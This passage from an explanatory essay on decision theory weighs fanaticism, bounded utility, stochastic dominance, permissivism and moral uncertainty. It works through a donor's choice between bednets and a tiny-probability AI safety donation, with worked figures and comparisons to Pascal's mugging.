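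Kosonen's thesis includes the general result that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection, a principle this example violates, together imply that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's strongest objection to moderate views therefore also applies to his own view. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem does not depend on maximising expected value, since anyone reckless enough to take the devil's last ticket can construct a similar game.

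Kosonen notes, citing Russell and Isaacs, that fanatics are exposed to money pumps too, because people with no upper limit on utility violate versions of independence that cover infinitely many outcomes. But according to Tarsney, Goodsell has shown that a theory that allows unlimited utility can still be consistent if it gives up the infinite version of independence.

Another difficulty is that fanatics have to rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that could build a utopia but is not quite certain that infinite value is impossible. It might instead spend nearly everything on looking for a way to create infinite value, and never stop. They suggest that for now this may change people's reasons more than their actions, because if infinite value is possible, a flourishing future civilisation is probably best placed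 to achieve it. Shivani might still give to AI safety, but mainly because of that remote possibility rather than the 12 trillion people.

Moderates also have a positive argument. Monton points out that a person lives only once, so extreme long shots don't have time to average out. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when only the person's own life is at stake. But how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and among enough people even very long shots sometimes succeed. For a chance as small as Charity Z's, though, that would take far more people than have ever lived.

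The intuition that tiny chances should not count is weaker evidence than it seems. Wilkinson cites studies in which many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a risk-free one, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people wrongly treat 1% as zero, their instincts about 1 in 10 billion may be unreliable too.

### Putting a ceiling on value

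Bounded utility, which puts a ceiling on how much good an outcome can contain, satisfies independence and is not fanatical in the usual sense. Tarsney explains why it can still favour a small reduction in extinction risk over bednets. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world is already close to the ceiling, so saving another life adds almost nothing. Extinction would leave the world far below the ceiling, so even a slight reduction in that risk remains valuable.

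The effect can be large. Suppose the utility of n future lives is

utility = 1 − e^(−n/K)

where K sets how quickly extra lives stop mattering. When n equals K, utility has reached 63% of its ceiling. With N = 12 trillion future lives if humanity survives, the two gifts are worth:

- AI safety: d × (1 − e^(−N/K))
- Bednets: about (2.5/K) × [p + (1 − p) × e^(−N/K)]

The table uses Shivani's original estimates, with p at 1 in 1,000 and d at 1 in 10 billion.

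| K | Value of the AI safety gift compared with the bednets |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | 480 times as much |
| 1 trillion lives | About 40,000 times as much |
| 10 billion lives | 400 times as much |
| 25 million lives | The same |

When K is 1 trillion, AI safety looks far better with the ceiling than without it. Almost all the bednets' remaining value comes from the 1 in 1,000 chance that a catastrophe is coming anyway, which would leave few other lives to add to the ones they save.

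The answer changes if Shivani puts the ceiling on the good she does herself. Suppose she counts lives in full up to 1 billion and gives no weight to any beyond that. Her AI safety gift is then worth at most a billion lives multiplied by 1 in 10 billion, or 0.1 lives, which is less than the bednets are worth. The bednets remain the better choice unless she raises the ceiling above 25 billion. As with threshold rules, the answer depends on whether she is judging the state of the world or her own contribution to it.

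Both versions have problems. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss in which tails brings an hour of misery and heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close to the ceiling, a person would refuse one more second of misery on tails even if it raised the prize to 10⁸⁰ years. Kosonen shows that if the value of the world depends on the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a ceiling can favour options that are better for no one and worse for some.

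### When neither gift is required

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a theory with a single requirement, that a person must not choose an option if another stochastically dominates it. Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes this requirement much stronger, in the way Wilkinson describes, although on its own it seems to allow almost any attitude to risk. Under such uncertainty, options with a higher expected value often dominate the alternatives, and a person must then choose them. This happens less easily when the higher expected value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

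If Shivani's uncertainty about the rest of the world has the shape and width in Wilkinson's example, this theory requires her to give to AI safety. If it is much narrower, she may choose either gift. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that reasonable people are uncertain enough when the chance of success is at least 1 in 1 billion, and probably when it is much smaller. They cannot be sure, for example, how many other planets have life. Shivani's original estimate of the chance of success is 1 in 10 billion, but it rises to 1 in 1 billion if she puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%.

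The theory separates Shivani from Pascal less clearly than she might hope. By the same formula, Pascal must give up one happy day for the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion chance if the scale of his background uncertainty is 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 340 billion lives of 80 years. That is only 14 times the scale that would require Shivani to choose AI safety.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney recommends a different middle position, which he calls permissivism. A person can reject fanaticism without having to prefer the safe option. They may have no settled preference between a certain benefit and a tiny chance of something enormous, and choose either without making a mistake. Shivani could buy bednets, and another donor with the same estimates could give to AI safety.

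To avoid going in circles, such a person has to remember past choices. In the example with ten trades, Shivani's only firm preference at the start is for saving 11 lives for certain over saving 10. Each time she accepts a trade, she commits herself to treating the new plan as at least as good as the old one. She can keep favouring safe options for nine trades, but she must refuse the tenth, because it would leave her with a plan that is certainly worse than the one she started with.

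Tarsney admits that his argument gives no reason to prefer this position to fanaticism, apart from how implausible fanaticism seems. It also does little to help Shivani decide. But it does undermine the common criticism that giving to AI safety is irrational merely because the chance of success is tiny, though it also implies that declining to give is not irrational.

### A donor who is unsure which rule is right

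Every option has serious problems, so Shivani may not be confident in any of them. She could weight each rule's verdict by how likely she thinks the rule is to be correct. Suppose she has 99% confidence in her threshold rule and 1% in expected value, and both rules count lives on the same scale.

| Rule | Her confidence | AI safety | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline state discounting | 99% | 0 lives | 2.5 lives |
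| Expected value | 1% | 1,200 lives | 2.5 lives |
| Weighted average | | 12 lives | 2.5 lives |

She gives to AI safety on the basis of expected value, although she is almost sure that expected value is the wrong rule. Bednets are the better choice only if her confidence in expected value is below about 1 in 480, and that figure would be lower if the future were larger.

Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this for theories that rank options by expected utility. If a person handles uncertainty about the theories by expected utility too, and prefers any option that is better on every theory, then even the slightest confidence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. Shivani therefore loses the protection she wanted from a threshold when she weights the verdicts. If Pascal weighted his rules as she does, the mugger's original offer of an expected 100 days would be worth one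 day to him, exactly the value of his wallet, so the mugger would only have to promise slightly more to get it.

Some philosophers reject this kind of weighting. Beckstead and Thomas mention a view called My Favourite Theory, on which people should follow the theory they find most plausible. Shivani would then buy bednets even if she were only 51% confident in her threshold, so a small change in her confidence could redirect the whole $10,000.

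She could also divide the money in proportion to her confidence in each rule. If she were 60% confident in the threshold rule and 40% in expected value, she would spend $6,000 on bednets and $4,000 on AI safety. The bednets would save 1.5 lives. The AI safety gift would have a 1 in 25 billion chance of averting a catastrophe. That chance is worth 480 lives in expectation, or nothing if chances that small should be ignored.

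Neither rule would choose this split. By the threshold rule, Shivani gives up one life for nothing, and by expected value she gives up about 720. In return, the size of the possible future no longer determines her whole budget. Even if she came to expect 10²⁴ future lives instead of 12 trillion, AI safety would still get $4,000. The same policy would protect most of Pascal's money, because the mugger could never get more than the share Pascal set aside for expected value, however many happy days he promised.
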